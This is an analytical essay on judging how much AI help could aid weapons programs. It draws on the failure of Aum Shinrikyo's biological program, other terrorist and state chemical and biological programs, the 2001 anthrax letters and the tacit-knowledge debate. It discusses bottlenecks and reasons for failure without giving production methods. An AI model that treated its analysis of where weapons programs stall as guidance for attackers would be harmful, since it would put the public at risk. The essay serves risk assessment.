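A grader who has never seen a plan succeed or fail can still check the arithmetic, notice a missing step or reject a plan that breaks a law of physics. Passing a plan is harder to justify, because one serious mistake can make a plan fail, and the mistake may involve something the grader hasn't thought of. Such a grader can report finding no reason why the plan would fail, but can't convert that into an 80% chance of success, because nobody has checked whether about 80 of every 100 plans with that score work. Most people who grade AI-assisted weapons plans are in this position.

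Better software does not necessarily help. A senior weapons designer told the anthropologist in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own excellent judgment. Experts with good codes can also go wrong when they move beyond what they have tested. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore for fusion experiments, was supposed to reach a goal by late 2012 of getting more energy out of a fusion target than the laser put in. That year, the Energy Department complained that its shots were producing less energy than the codes predicted. The facility reached the goal in December 2022.

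Agreement between graders can't replace outcomes either, because experts with the same training and the same computer codes can all make the same mistake. Agreement does show that a grade doesn't depend on which expert gave it. Weapons designers told the anthropologist that they trusted the untested stockpile partly because they agreed with one another so much.

Easterling (2001) argues in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Models* for designing experiments specifically to measure how well a model predicts. Human graders should be tested the same way. They should commit to predictions before anyone knows the outcome, on tasks where someone will safely learn the result, and keep a record of their errors. Without such a record, a grade should come with a statement that nobody has checked it against actual outcomes.

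### Publishing the basis of a grade

The government had good reason to withhold the design, and both Burr and the Archive accept the need for caution. But an agency could often publish a summary of how it graded a design without helping anyone build a weapon. The summary could include the pass mark, the version the assessors saw, the methods they used and the accuracy of their earlier predictions. For the Livermore design, outsiders have only the names of two reviewers and fragments of their critique.

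When even a summary would be too sensitive, outsiders with security clearances can check the evidence on the public's behalf. Before the 1987 report to Congress, a committee that advised the University of California spent many days with weapons designers, read classified material and released its conclusions. The committee was not fully independent, because the university managed the laboratories. In May 1993, when the laboratory directors wanted more nuclear tests, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited three physicists who favored a test ban, including Kidder, to argue with the directors in front of her. One of the other two physicists got his clearance in a day. On the second afternoon, a director volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing, given the same resources as before.

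A review of this kind could still examine the Nth Country design, because the physicists' full report exists. A member of the public requested it through MuckRock, a website for public-records requests. The National Nuclear Security Administration replied that it had found the report, but that the declassification review would take "quite a long time". The agency pointed him to the summary report, which was already public.

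## Why did Aum Shinrikyo's biological program fail?

Aum Shinrikyo attacked repeatedly with biological weapons between 1990 and 1993 and, as far as anyone knows, made no one ill. The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the cult never had a harmful agent to release. If so, the program failed so early that it provides little evidence about how hard the later stages would have been.

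### From yoga school to weapons program

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten.

The cult's violence also grew gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the cult secretly burned the body. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars campaigning in a parliamentary election and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this defeat changed the cult's goal from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

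After the defeat in the February 1990 election, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain a biological agent. Bleek dates the first attacks to early 1990, so the work can have taken a few months at most. Nobody noticed the attacks, whose targets included the areas around the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport, two American naval bases and the headquarters of a rival religious group.

That autumn the police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara revived the biological program in 1992, and in 1993 the cult attacked with a second agent and then with the first again. A glossary published with Bleek's essay lists six biological attacks, but the number depends on whether releases at several places count as one attack or many.

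Aum had about $1 billion in assets, according to a Japanese government estimate cited in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Members who wanted to reach a higher state of consciousness had to give the cult everything they owned. The cult also ran noodle shops and computer stores, and charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly synchronized the wearer's brain waves with Asahara's. But the $1 billion included land and buildings and was not a weapons budget. Bleek says only that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, including chemical ones.

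Aum also had educated members, including a cardiac specialist, an organic chemist and several physicists, according to the Senate staff. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological program, had graduated from a veterinary school and then studied viruses and genetic engineering at Kyoto University, according to the Associated Press (2018). Tomomasa Nakagawa, another senior member of the program, was a doctor. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the cult's crimes, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

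### How outsiders learned about it

The police investigated Aum in earnest only after the subway attack of March 1995, and they needed evidence for murder trials. Unlike the sarin attacks, the biological attacks had no victims, so investigators had little reason to work out why they had failed. Officers had taken samples in 1993, after neighbors of a cult building complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

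Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, checked every allegation about Aum and biological weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999), he concluded that each effort had either failed or never existed, and he traced how writers had repeated one another's false stories. The US Justice Department's library still confuses the biological program with the sarin attack on the subway, which killed more than a dozen people. It describes Rosenau's article on the program as a study of "the failure" of that attack.

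The fullest account comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he noticed that people were debating hypothetically whether terrorists could build such weapons when one group had already tried. He told VICE that he asked Japanese officials to pass on a request for interviews, and some of the imprisoned Aum members agreed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on these interviews and on letters from former leaders. It was published by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington whose board Danzig chaired, and a second edition in 2012 added new analysis. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological program before these interviews.

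The interviews have limits as a source of technical facts. Danzig asked in 2008 about events of the early 1990s, so the prisoners may have forgotten or confused details. Endo, the most important witness to the earliest stage of the work, declined to talk, and other leaders said they did not know where he had obtained some of the material.

Nobody can fill that gap now, because Japan executed Endo and the other 12 Aum members on its death row in July 2018, as the German broadcaster DW reported. In *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, Mori writes that he interviewed six of the condemned in prison, and he lists Nakagawa among them but not Endo.

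### What a prisoner can know

Former members can reliably describe what they saw, ordered or feared. They can explain that the cult dismantled its facilities in 1990 because they believed the police were coming. They can also report that nobody fell ill. Colleagues are unlikely to have forgotten or misunderstood it when one member nearly drowned in a vat of supposedly deadly toxin and showed no symptoms.

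Cult members' accounts are much less reliable about what was in the vat. Nakagawa could describe its contents only from the cult's own tests, which were unclear. For example, some of the mice on which the cult tried the toxin died, but nobody established that the toxin had killed them. Witnesses can also be wrong about what they saw. Danzig and colleagues used one member's recollections to estimate how much liquid the cult had made, and the total was so enormous that Bleek suggests treating the recollections with some skepticism.

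Prisoners may also distort their accounts. A man sentenced to death for mass murder might prefer to remember the biological program as inept, or his own role in it as minor.

Physical samples are better evidence than testimony because they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Scientists later analyzed a sample from the 1993 attacks and found that the material was harmless, but this result covers only one agent on one occasion. For the rest of the program, outsiders must rely on testimony and the absence of casualties.

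The interviews did change one part of the story, the explanation for the harmless material. Earlier writers had attributed it to a clerical error, a trial run or sabotage, but two leaders told Danzig's team that the people working on it had known of the problem and had an ambitious scientific plan to overcome it. Bleek finds this plausible but speculative, and thinks the plan was almost certainly beyond their abilities. If the two leaders were right, the cult was overconfident rather than ignorant. The difference matters to an evaluator because someone who overrates their own ability needs different help from someone who lacks a fact, and a test of factual questions would measure only whether an AI supplies missing facts.

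### What went wrong inside the cult

Danzig emphasizes that Endo was trained as a virologist, not a bacteriologist. At the launch of the study, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bleek agrees that Endo lacked the relevant tacit knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to give in hindsight. If the attacks had killed people, the same writers could have cited Endo's veterinary degree and postgraduate research to explain the success. The Livermore physicists also worked outside their specialties and apparently succeeded, though only on paper and with expert help.

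Asahara's whims also hurt the program. Bleek finds no outside event that explains why it restarted in 1992, and attributes the decision to Asahara's mood. The cult's interests wandered too. Members were fascinated by plasma guns that could atomize human bodies and by mirrors several miles wide floating in space, and some went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for the cult's troubles with its other weapons. But Asahara also led the chemists who made sarin, so his character can't be the whole reason the biological work failed.

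A related criticism is that the cult spent too little time on technical problems. Bleek sees the same short attention span in its purchases of military hardware, which it made without working through the difficulties of using the equipment. The first attacks came only a few months after the 1990 election, which fits this pattern. The Livermore team, by contrast, kept refining its design long after it had a complete one.

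Secrecy probably made mistakes harder to catch. Many of the top leaders took part in the daily work of the weapons programs, according to Global Security Newswire, so few people outside their circle could have pointed out an error. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. Livermore's physicists worked in isolation too, but they could send written questions to experts, while Endo had nobody comparable to ask.

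Accounts differ on how much the police mattered, but they are compatible. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) lists freedom from official scrutiny among the cult's advantages, which makes its failure more striking. Danzig and colleagues also call the police "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action disrupted the weapons work and led the cult to shelve it several times. The officers who made the arrests in 1990 were investigating a land deal and did not know about the weapons. The cult still took its facilities apart, so fear of a raid can delay a secret program as much as a raid does.

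The cult's most damaging habit, at least for anyone trying to learn from the case, was going ahead without evidence that the previous step had worked. Bleek reports that it began making both agents in bulk before establishing that either was harmful, and released the products anyway.

The program may have failed partly because nobody wanted to bring Asahara bad news. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to win his favor, according to Global Security Newswire's account of the study. Nakagawa told Danzig that when he confessed his anguish over the murder of the lawyer's family, Asahara confined him to a small cell for a month to watch videos of Asahara preaching. He was punished for remorse, not for a failed experiment, but the punishment probably discouraged candor.

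According to Fumihiro Joyu, the cult's former spokesman, Asahara concluded from the program's failure that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. We have only Joyu's word for this. If it is true, Asahara was more willing to suspect the Americans of deception than to suspect that his own staff had failed to get anything to work.

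### Three accounts, not quite independent

Rosenau, Danzig and Bleek agree that the program was harder than officials and journalists had suggested, but they emphasize different things.

| Account | Evidence | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenau | What was public by 2001 | Technical hurdles, and a cult atmosphere hostile to scientific judgment |
| Danzig and colleagues | Interviews and letters from former leaders | Lack of practical skill, embellished progress reports and interruptions |
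| Bleek | Mostly the Danzig interviews, with earlier studies | Several likely failures at once, with bungling as important as difficulty |

Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's project and thanks Danzig for comments on his essay, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Rosenau's article is a better check because he wrote it years before the interviews. He had already identified the cult's poor judgment and the difficulty of acquiring a harmful agent as problems. The interviews added a lot of detail about how people behaved, but the overall diagnosis was much the same.

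Rosenau suggests that cults are the groups most interested in killing large numbers of people with biological weapons, and also the least suited to the work. If he is right, an evaluator estimating the baseline success rate for such groups should expect dysfunction like Aum's. A trial that gives sensible students a calm, well-run laboratory will leave this out. But Rosenau was generalizing mainly from Aum, so his suggestion is only a hypothesis about other cults.

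### A failure with too many causes

Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that it had several causes, any one of which might have been enough. He thinks the cult probably never obtained a harmful form of either agent. If the cult had obtained one, he expects it would have struggled to produce more. If it had succeeded, he thinks its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and the attacks would have sickened few outsiders, if any.

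This is a good reason to doubt that Aum came close, but it is weak evidence about which stage was hardest, because a program that fails at the first stage never properly tests the others.

Suppose a club tries to build the three-stage bicycle but chooses the wrong parts and ends up with something that doesn't roll. Its chances of getting through the three stages might have been 5%, 90% and 90%, or they might have been 5% at every stage. Either way, it had a 95% chance of failing at the first stage, so the failure fits both cases equally well. If someone guaranteed the club the right parts, its chance of finishing a bicycle would rise to 81% in the first case but only 0.25% in the second. We therefore can't tell from this one failure whether the help would provide a large uplift or almost none.

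With Aum we know even less, because nobody has established that the first stage was the one that failed. Bleek calls this only the most plausible hypothesis and describes the causes of the failure as "somewhat ambiguous". If we know only that the club's bicycle didn't roll, its chances of success at each stage could equally have been 90%, 90% and 5%, with the last stage the hardest. The glossary published with Bleek's essay states as fact that the cult "incorrectly produced" both agents, which is more than Bleek concludes.

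Bleek goes beyond this evidence when he writes that obtaining an agent is "likely the greatest hurdle" and that spreading it is secondary. He may be right, but the case suggests only that Aum failed to obtain a harmful agent. To rank the hurdles, we would also need to know how often groups that had such an agent completed the later stages, and Aum apparently never had one.

The later stages were not completely hidden, since members carried them out and witnesses described the work as crude. This makes Bleek's pessimism about those stages reasonable. But the material was probably harmless, so nobody could observe whether the crudeness mattered. Bleek's view that the later stages would have failed too is a feasibility grade without ground truth, which exists only for the overall result.

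### Bungling, difficulty and persistence

Bleek thinks Aum's struggles had as much to do with its "often bungling approach" as with the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, and he warns that a future group might be less inept. Rosenau gives more weight to the difficulty, although he too blames the cult's atmosphere.

Aum's case alone can't show how much of the failure came from the group's incompetence and how much from the difficulty of the task. A competent group attempting a very hard task and an incompetent group attempting a moderately hard one can both fail, and the results look the same from outside. Separating the two causes would require seeing competent groups attempt the same task, or Aum attempt an easier one. Aum's failure does show that wealth was not sufficient, but not how a poorer and better-organized group would have done.

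Aum's failure is evidence about every group with similar resources if the difficulty was inherent, but mostly evidence about Aum if bungling was the main cause. Danzig's team compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty and some are loaded, according to a 2011 press release from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). One group's failure is therefore a poor reason to relax about the next group.

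Aum also kept trying, which Danzig called "striking" at the launch. Persistence can make success much more likely if the attempts are independent. For example, ten attempts with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of at least one success. Aum's attempts were not independent, because the same few people ran them. If they used the same harmless material each time, repeating the attack did not improve their chances. For the same reason, six failed attacks by one group are much weaker evidence of difficulty than failures by six separate groups would be.

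The value of persistence therefore depends on whether people learn from their failures. The cult tried to correct some of its errors, and Bleek describes its work as trial and error. But it had trouble working out what had gone wrong, because an attack that hurt nobody looked the same whatever the cause. A trial of AI help that gives each participant a single attempt, or a few weeks, can't measure this kind of learning. Researchers could at least record whether participants notice that a step has failed before they go on to the next.

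Bleek also argues that failed attacks may be a warning of more successful ones, and that a firm police response to a group's early crimes may prevent worse. Aum fits this pattern, since it got away with murder and failed attacks for years before its chemists killed people. But we know about its early failures largely because of what it did later. Other groups may have failed once and given up without ever being investigated, so nobody can say how often a successful attack follows a failed one.

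## What do Aum's chemical attacks and other programs add?

Aum's chemical attacks killed people, but its biological program apparently never made anyone ill. Both programs had the same leader and funding and had to be hidden from the same police, so comparing them rules out some explanations for the biological failure. Other groups and governments ran programs that differed from Aum's in staff, money or secrecy, and these help test the remaining explanations.

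### One cult, two programs

The cult released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Together the attacks killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire. Estimates of the number injured in Tokyo range from more than 1,000, in Tucker's introduction to *Toxic Terror*, to more than 5,500, in Zanders' *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

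Asahara had wanted far more, hoping to start a war between the United States and Japan and bring down the Japanese government, as Leitenberg (2018) recounts in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*. Tucker thinks the Tokyo attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have, although the invisible poison spread a lot of fear.

Danzig attributed the difference between the programs mainly to training and familiarity. With chemical weapons, he said at the launch of his study, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", because the agents are familiar to a chemist. Endo, a virologist, lacked that familiarity with bacteria. The study also found that the cult could get supplies more easily for its chemical work.

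Asahara's leadership, the cult's fantasies and its fear of the police affected both the chemical and biological programs, so none of these was enough by itself to cause failure. They may still have mattered more to the biologists. If chemists can more often follow a written procedure, a bad atmosphere may do less damage to their work.

But the comparison can't show that training made the difference, because the programs also differed in their fields and supplies. Bleek writes that the chemical program ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it, so the chemists may have gained money and attention that the biologists lost. To separate the effect of training from that of the field, we would also need cases of untrained people attempting chemical weapons and trained people attempting biological ones, and Aum provides neither.

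### Chemists who failed

The Al-Abud network in Iraq comes close to the first missing case. Starting in late 2003, this insurgent group, which included former officials of Saddam Hussein's government, recruited one chemist and then another to make chemical weapons. Neither produced the agents the group wanted, and American investigators broke up the network by June 2004. Leitenberg calls both chemists incompetent. Their failure suggests that not just any recruit can make chemical weapons, although the network had only months and Aum had years.

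The Islamic State (ISIS) was in a much better position than Aum because it had a large income and controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, where it could work without hiding. In 2015, by Leitenberg's account, it became the first non-state group in about 22 years to make a chemical warfare agent of the kind armies have used. The quality was poor, and he found no reported deaths, so money and freedom from the police did not guarantee a better result than Aum's. Western officials spoke of highly trained professionals, but Leitenberg thinks one French citizen did the work, and he considers the reports of scientific help muddled or spurious. We therefore can't say whether ISIS had trained staff.

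### Al-Qaeda's biological effort

Al-Qaeda's program in Afghanistan before 2001 resembled Aum's biological program in staffing, but it was much smaller. Leitenberg describes it as a "mildly serious effort" with no results, and the group never had a harmful agent. It gave the work to a man with a bachelor's degree who had run blood and urine tests as a medical technician in the Malaysian army. It also paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain materials and equipment abroad, but he failed. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists offered advice, but this apparently didn't help the biological work.

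Al-Qaeda had become interested in biological weapons partly because its enemies seemed so worried about them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, its deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easily people could make them. Philip Egert quotes this in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of a book on biological weapons programs. Public warnings can evidently increase the number of attempts even if they don't help anyone succeed.

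### The 2001 letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and members of Congress. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, announcing that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had died in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

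Several reviewers have since criticised the scientific part of the case. A National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The Justice Department replied that the science had provided a critical lead but that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI's genetic tracing at times lacked precision, consistency and adequate standards, as PBS reported in *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014).

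The auditors took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Many of his co-workers have joined the debate over whether he could have made and mailed the material, according to the Associated Press' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014). Rush Holt, a congressman whose district was a target of the letters, said the audit confirmed that the FBI's conclusions were not definitive. He called for an independent review of the whole investigation. Chemistry World's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* (2014) reports that other critics wanted to reopen the case.

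These criticisms make the case against Ivins less certain, but they don't implicate anyone else. If a different specialist from a defense laboratory sent the letters, the lesson about skill and access would be the same. The attack would be much more worrying if the sender had managed it without years of training or a government laboratory. Leitenberg accepts the official account and calls the letters the "one outstanding exception" in 25 years of terrorist efforts.

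With the letters, there is an example for each combination of field and training:

| | People trained for the work | People not trained for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Aum: 20 deaths | Al-Abud network: none of the agents it wanted |
| Biological | 2001 letters, if the official account is right: 5 deaths | Aum and al-Qaeda: no known illness |

The trained people in the table killed and the untrained people did not, which seems to support Danzig, but the trained people also had other advantages. Ivins, if he did it, already had a laboratory and legitimate access to dangerous materials, so we can't tell from his case what his skill would have achieved without them. Aum's chemists had much more money and time than Al-Abud's.

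The labels are also suspect because people applied them after seeing the results. Leitenberg's main evidence that the Iraqi chemists were incompetent is that they failed. If we call people unskilled because they failed, we will always find that unskilled people fail. Researchers can avoid this in uplift studies by testing participants' skills before the work starts.

### What governments got for their money

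Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such programs rarely achieve the expected results, however much their sponsors invest. She estimates that the Soviet program cost about $35 billion over sixty years and Aum's biological work about $10 million. Iraq spent more than $80 million in the last five years of its twenty-year program.

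The Soviet Union built up large stocks of biological weapons but largely failed to develop the new generation it had pursued since the 1970s. Iraq produced ineffective bombs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes these failures largely to how the programs managed people and knowledge. In the Soviet program, rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led some staff to fake results.

She gave other examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leaders of secret programs need people who won't defect, so they tend to choose loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist with no expertise in biology in charge of one of its facilities. Even the leading virologists who staffed a new Soviet laboratory in the 1970s took about five years to learn the work, although experienced weapons scientists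 trained them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

Money clearly did not bring quick success, but the reason is harder to establish. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, asks how the Soviet program accomplished anything if its management was as bad as Iraq's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to the Soviet Union's long history of research in related sciences. Hymans suggests that the Soviet program's size also protected its scientists from Moscow, whereas Iraq's scientists had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. Either explanation could be right, and comparing the two programs can't settle the question because they differed in size, duration and scientific tradition.

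Hymans also complains that the book never says exactly what counts as success. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility and killed dozens of people. He notes that it might have killed tens of thousands in different weather, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. A program can fall short of military goals and still be extremely dangerous to civilians. Hymans argues that the South African program, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a failure, did what its sponsors mainly wanted by supplying poisons for assassinations.

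Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist in the roundtable, wanted broader criteria for success and a table comparing all the cases. Researchers running an uplift study also have to choose what counts as success. If participants have to grow a harmless culture, the measured uplift may depend on whether any growth counts or only a pure culture.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose researchers know of five comparable programs, and all five failed. Even if each had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is therefore reasonably compatible with any true success rate from zero to 45%.

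The same calculation for other numbers of failures shows how slowly the range shrinks:

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate that would still produce such a run about one time in twenty |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Researchers would need about 300 failures in a row to show by counting alone that the success rate is below 1%. Far fewer terrorist programs are known. The failures would also have to be independent, which Aum's repeated attacks were not.

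The count leaves out details such as how far a program got. Al-Qaeda's biological program never obtained a harmful agent, which is much stronger evidence that it was far from succeeding than the mere fact that it failed. But such details are mostly evidence about al-Qaeda, and we can infer little from them about a group with better staff.

The success rate of these programs depends on which cases we count and how we define success. Bleek considers Aum and the 2001 letters the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. The letters killed people and Aum's biological attacks did not, so the observed success rate is 50%. If we add al-Qaeda, which never got as far as a biological attack, the rate falls to one in three. If success means killing hundreds of people, it falls to zero. With at most three cases, none of these rates is a sound basis for estimating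 what the next group will achieve.

### Which programs become public

The known programs are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders learned about much of al-Qaeda's weapons work because American forces invaded Afghanistan, and groups that gave up early may be missing from the record. A successful mass attack would be hard to overlook, so most of the unknown terrorist programs probably failed. The true success rate may therefore be lower than the rate among known cases.

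A different bias can make secret programs look less competent than they are, because careless programs are more likely to be discovered. Suppose that careless people run 80 of 100 secret programs and careful people run the other 20. If investigators discover half of the careless programs but only a tenth of the careful ones, the public will know about 40 careless programs and 2 careful ones. About 95% of the known programs will be careless, compared with 80% of all programs. Anyone who treats the known cases as typical will overestimate how likely the next group is to be careless.

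Some failures also get more attention than they deserve. Leitenberg complains that pictures of al-Qaeda poisoning caged animals appeared in hundreds of journal papers, contractor studies and news reports, although he doesn't think the experiments amounted to chemical warfare. He is equally sceptical of programs that nobody has documented. About ten years before he wrote, two American officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They offered no evidence, and he had seen no sign of such groups since.

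The number of attacks also depends on how many groups try. Egert argues that terrorists weigh the time and cost of a weapon that may never work against simpler weapons they can use on a date they choose. Attacks could therefore be rare because nearly everyone who tries fails, or because hardly anyone tries. If AI persuaded more people to try, attacks could become more common even if it didn't improve anyone's chance of success.

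### Two readings of a quiet quarter-century

Leitenberg concluded in 2018 that the threat from terrorists was "very low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After Aum and the 2001 letters, prominent politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons within five or ten years, but none happened. He also knew of no case in which people or materials from a government's biological program had reached terrorists.

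He thinks official risk assessments were misleading because they started too late in the process. Analysts ran millions of simulations of how an agent would spread, but they assumed the attackers already had a high-quality product and did not discuss who could have made it. This is a serious objection, because multiplying the harm from a successful attack by an unexamined chance of success can produce almost any estimate of risk. AI trials that skip the early steps have the same weakness.

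The quiet period is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but much weaker evidence that the risk is tiny. If mass-casualty attacks happened at random about once every five years on average, the chance of none in 25 years would be less than 1%. If they happened once every 25 years, that chance would be more than a third. Leitenberg was also writing before AI chatbots were widely available, so his estimate describes only the baseline risk without them.

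Bleek and Danzig find Aum more worrying, because a later group may be more competent. How likely that is depends partly on why past groups were so badly run. If it was bad luck, sooner or later a well-run group will try. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that bad management results largely from secrecy, because a group that fears discovery promotes loyal people and keeps colleagues from talking to one another. Hymans adds that the states and groups that most want these weapons routinely violate the norms that good science depends on. On this view, a competent and secret program is possible but unlikely.

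Their argument is persuasive for organisations, and the Iraqi and South African programs support it. It applies less well to someone working alone, who doesn't have to choose staff for loyalty or keep colleagues apart. Hymans calls the idea of a terrorist making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". The person the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked in an Army laboratory, so he would not have needed a makeshift one.

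## Was hands-on skill the real barrier?

A common explanation for the failed programs is that their members lacked tacit knowledge, the kind that people can't write down. If so, an AI system that only produces text might give an attacker little uplift. History supports part of this argument, since documents alone often weren't enough. But the cases rarely show whether people lacked a skill that takes years to learn, a skill that takes weeks, or a way to find out that their work had failed.

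### Can the world forget how to build a bomb?

The best-known version of the argument is about nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that part of what weapons designers know exists only in the designers, not in words, equations or diagrams. If they all retired without training successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have "uninvented" the bomb. The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to relearn the rest, much as the first designers did.

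In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists compare this knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints their full argument, which begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Some physicists had expected its work to be easy. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that once they had the plutonium, it would be obvious how to put a bomb together. The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, called for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The planners clearly underestimated the work, but that doesn't prove that it depended on knowledge nobody could write down. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, and a lot of engineering takes great effort even when the methods can be written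 down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. They put the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen at most. The designers insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgment. They are well placed to know how much judgment their work takes, but they also have an interest in being hard to replace.

The third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Some British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain also took longer than the original project and ended up with a different design. The Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium in a country wrecked by war,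 though, so we can't tell how much of the four years was spent relearning skills.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion by noting that people in a later program know more about how hard the task is, and can hire others with relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work. They also couldn't rule out that a group content with a crude weapon would need much less hands-on skill.

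In her interview with Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cited research from the mid-1990s in which American weapons scientists said it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist. The three men at Livermore needed about three person-years to produce a design that the laboratory considered credible. Both figures could be right, because completing one design on paper requires less expertise than judging many designs, as a professional must, and the team had expert help.

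### Why protocols weren't enough

In her 2014 book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that expertise, and the working conditions in which people build and share it, are greater barriers to making biological weapons than materials or documents. She has since applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

Her best evidence is a transfer inside the Soviet program. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the weapon from them. They filled the gaps only after a team from Russia came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to the new site, and the weapon they produced differed from the original. The whole effort took five years. The factory's initial failure is more informative than most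 because the staff already had the documents and samples.

She thinks biology makes such transfers harder because living organisms are unpredictable and skill with one does not carry over well to another. She told Hear This Idea that programs that failed with one agent and switched to a second were in effect starting again.

She also doubts that AI can fill the gap for novices, because they can't tell when its guidance is wrong and even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and expertise. The evidence partly supports her, but it also complicates the idea that hands-on skill was the barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial, found that wrong advice from the models contributed to the novices' failures.

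Experts may overlook their own tacit knowledge. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. He concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists responded in the same way. The revised answer is probably better informed, but her question also invited people to list difficulties, which can make a task look harder than it is.

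### Hard to write down, easy to learn

"Tacit knowledge" covers several things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an article for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, use a classification with three kinds:

- **Weak** tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A bicycle mechanic may know that one brand of wheel needs gentler handling and never have mentioned it to anyone.
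- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A racing team may change a wheel in seconds although no member could describe everyone's part in it.

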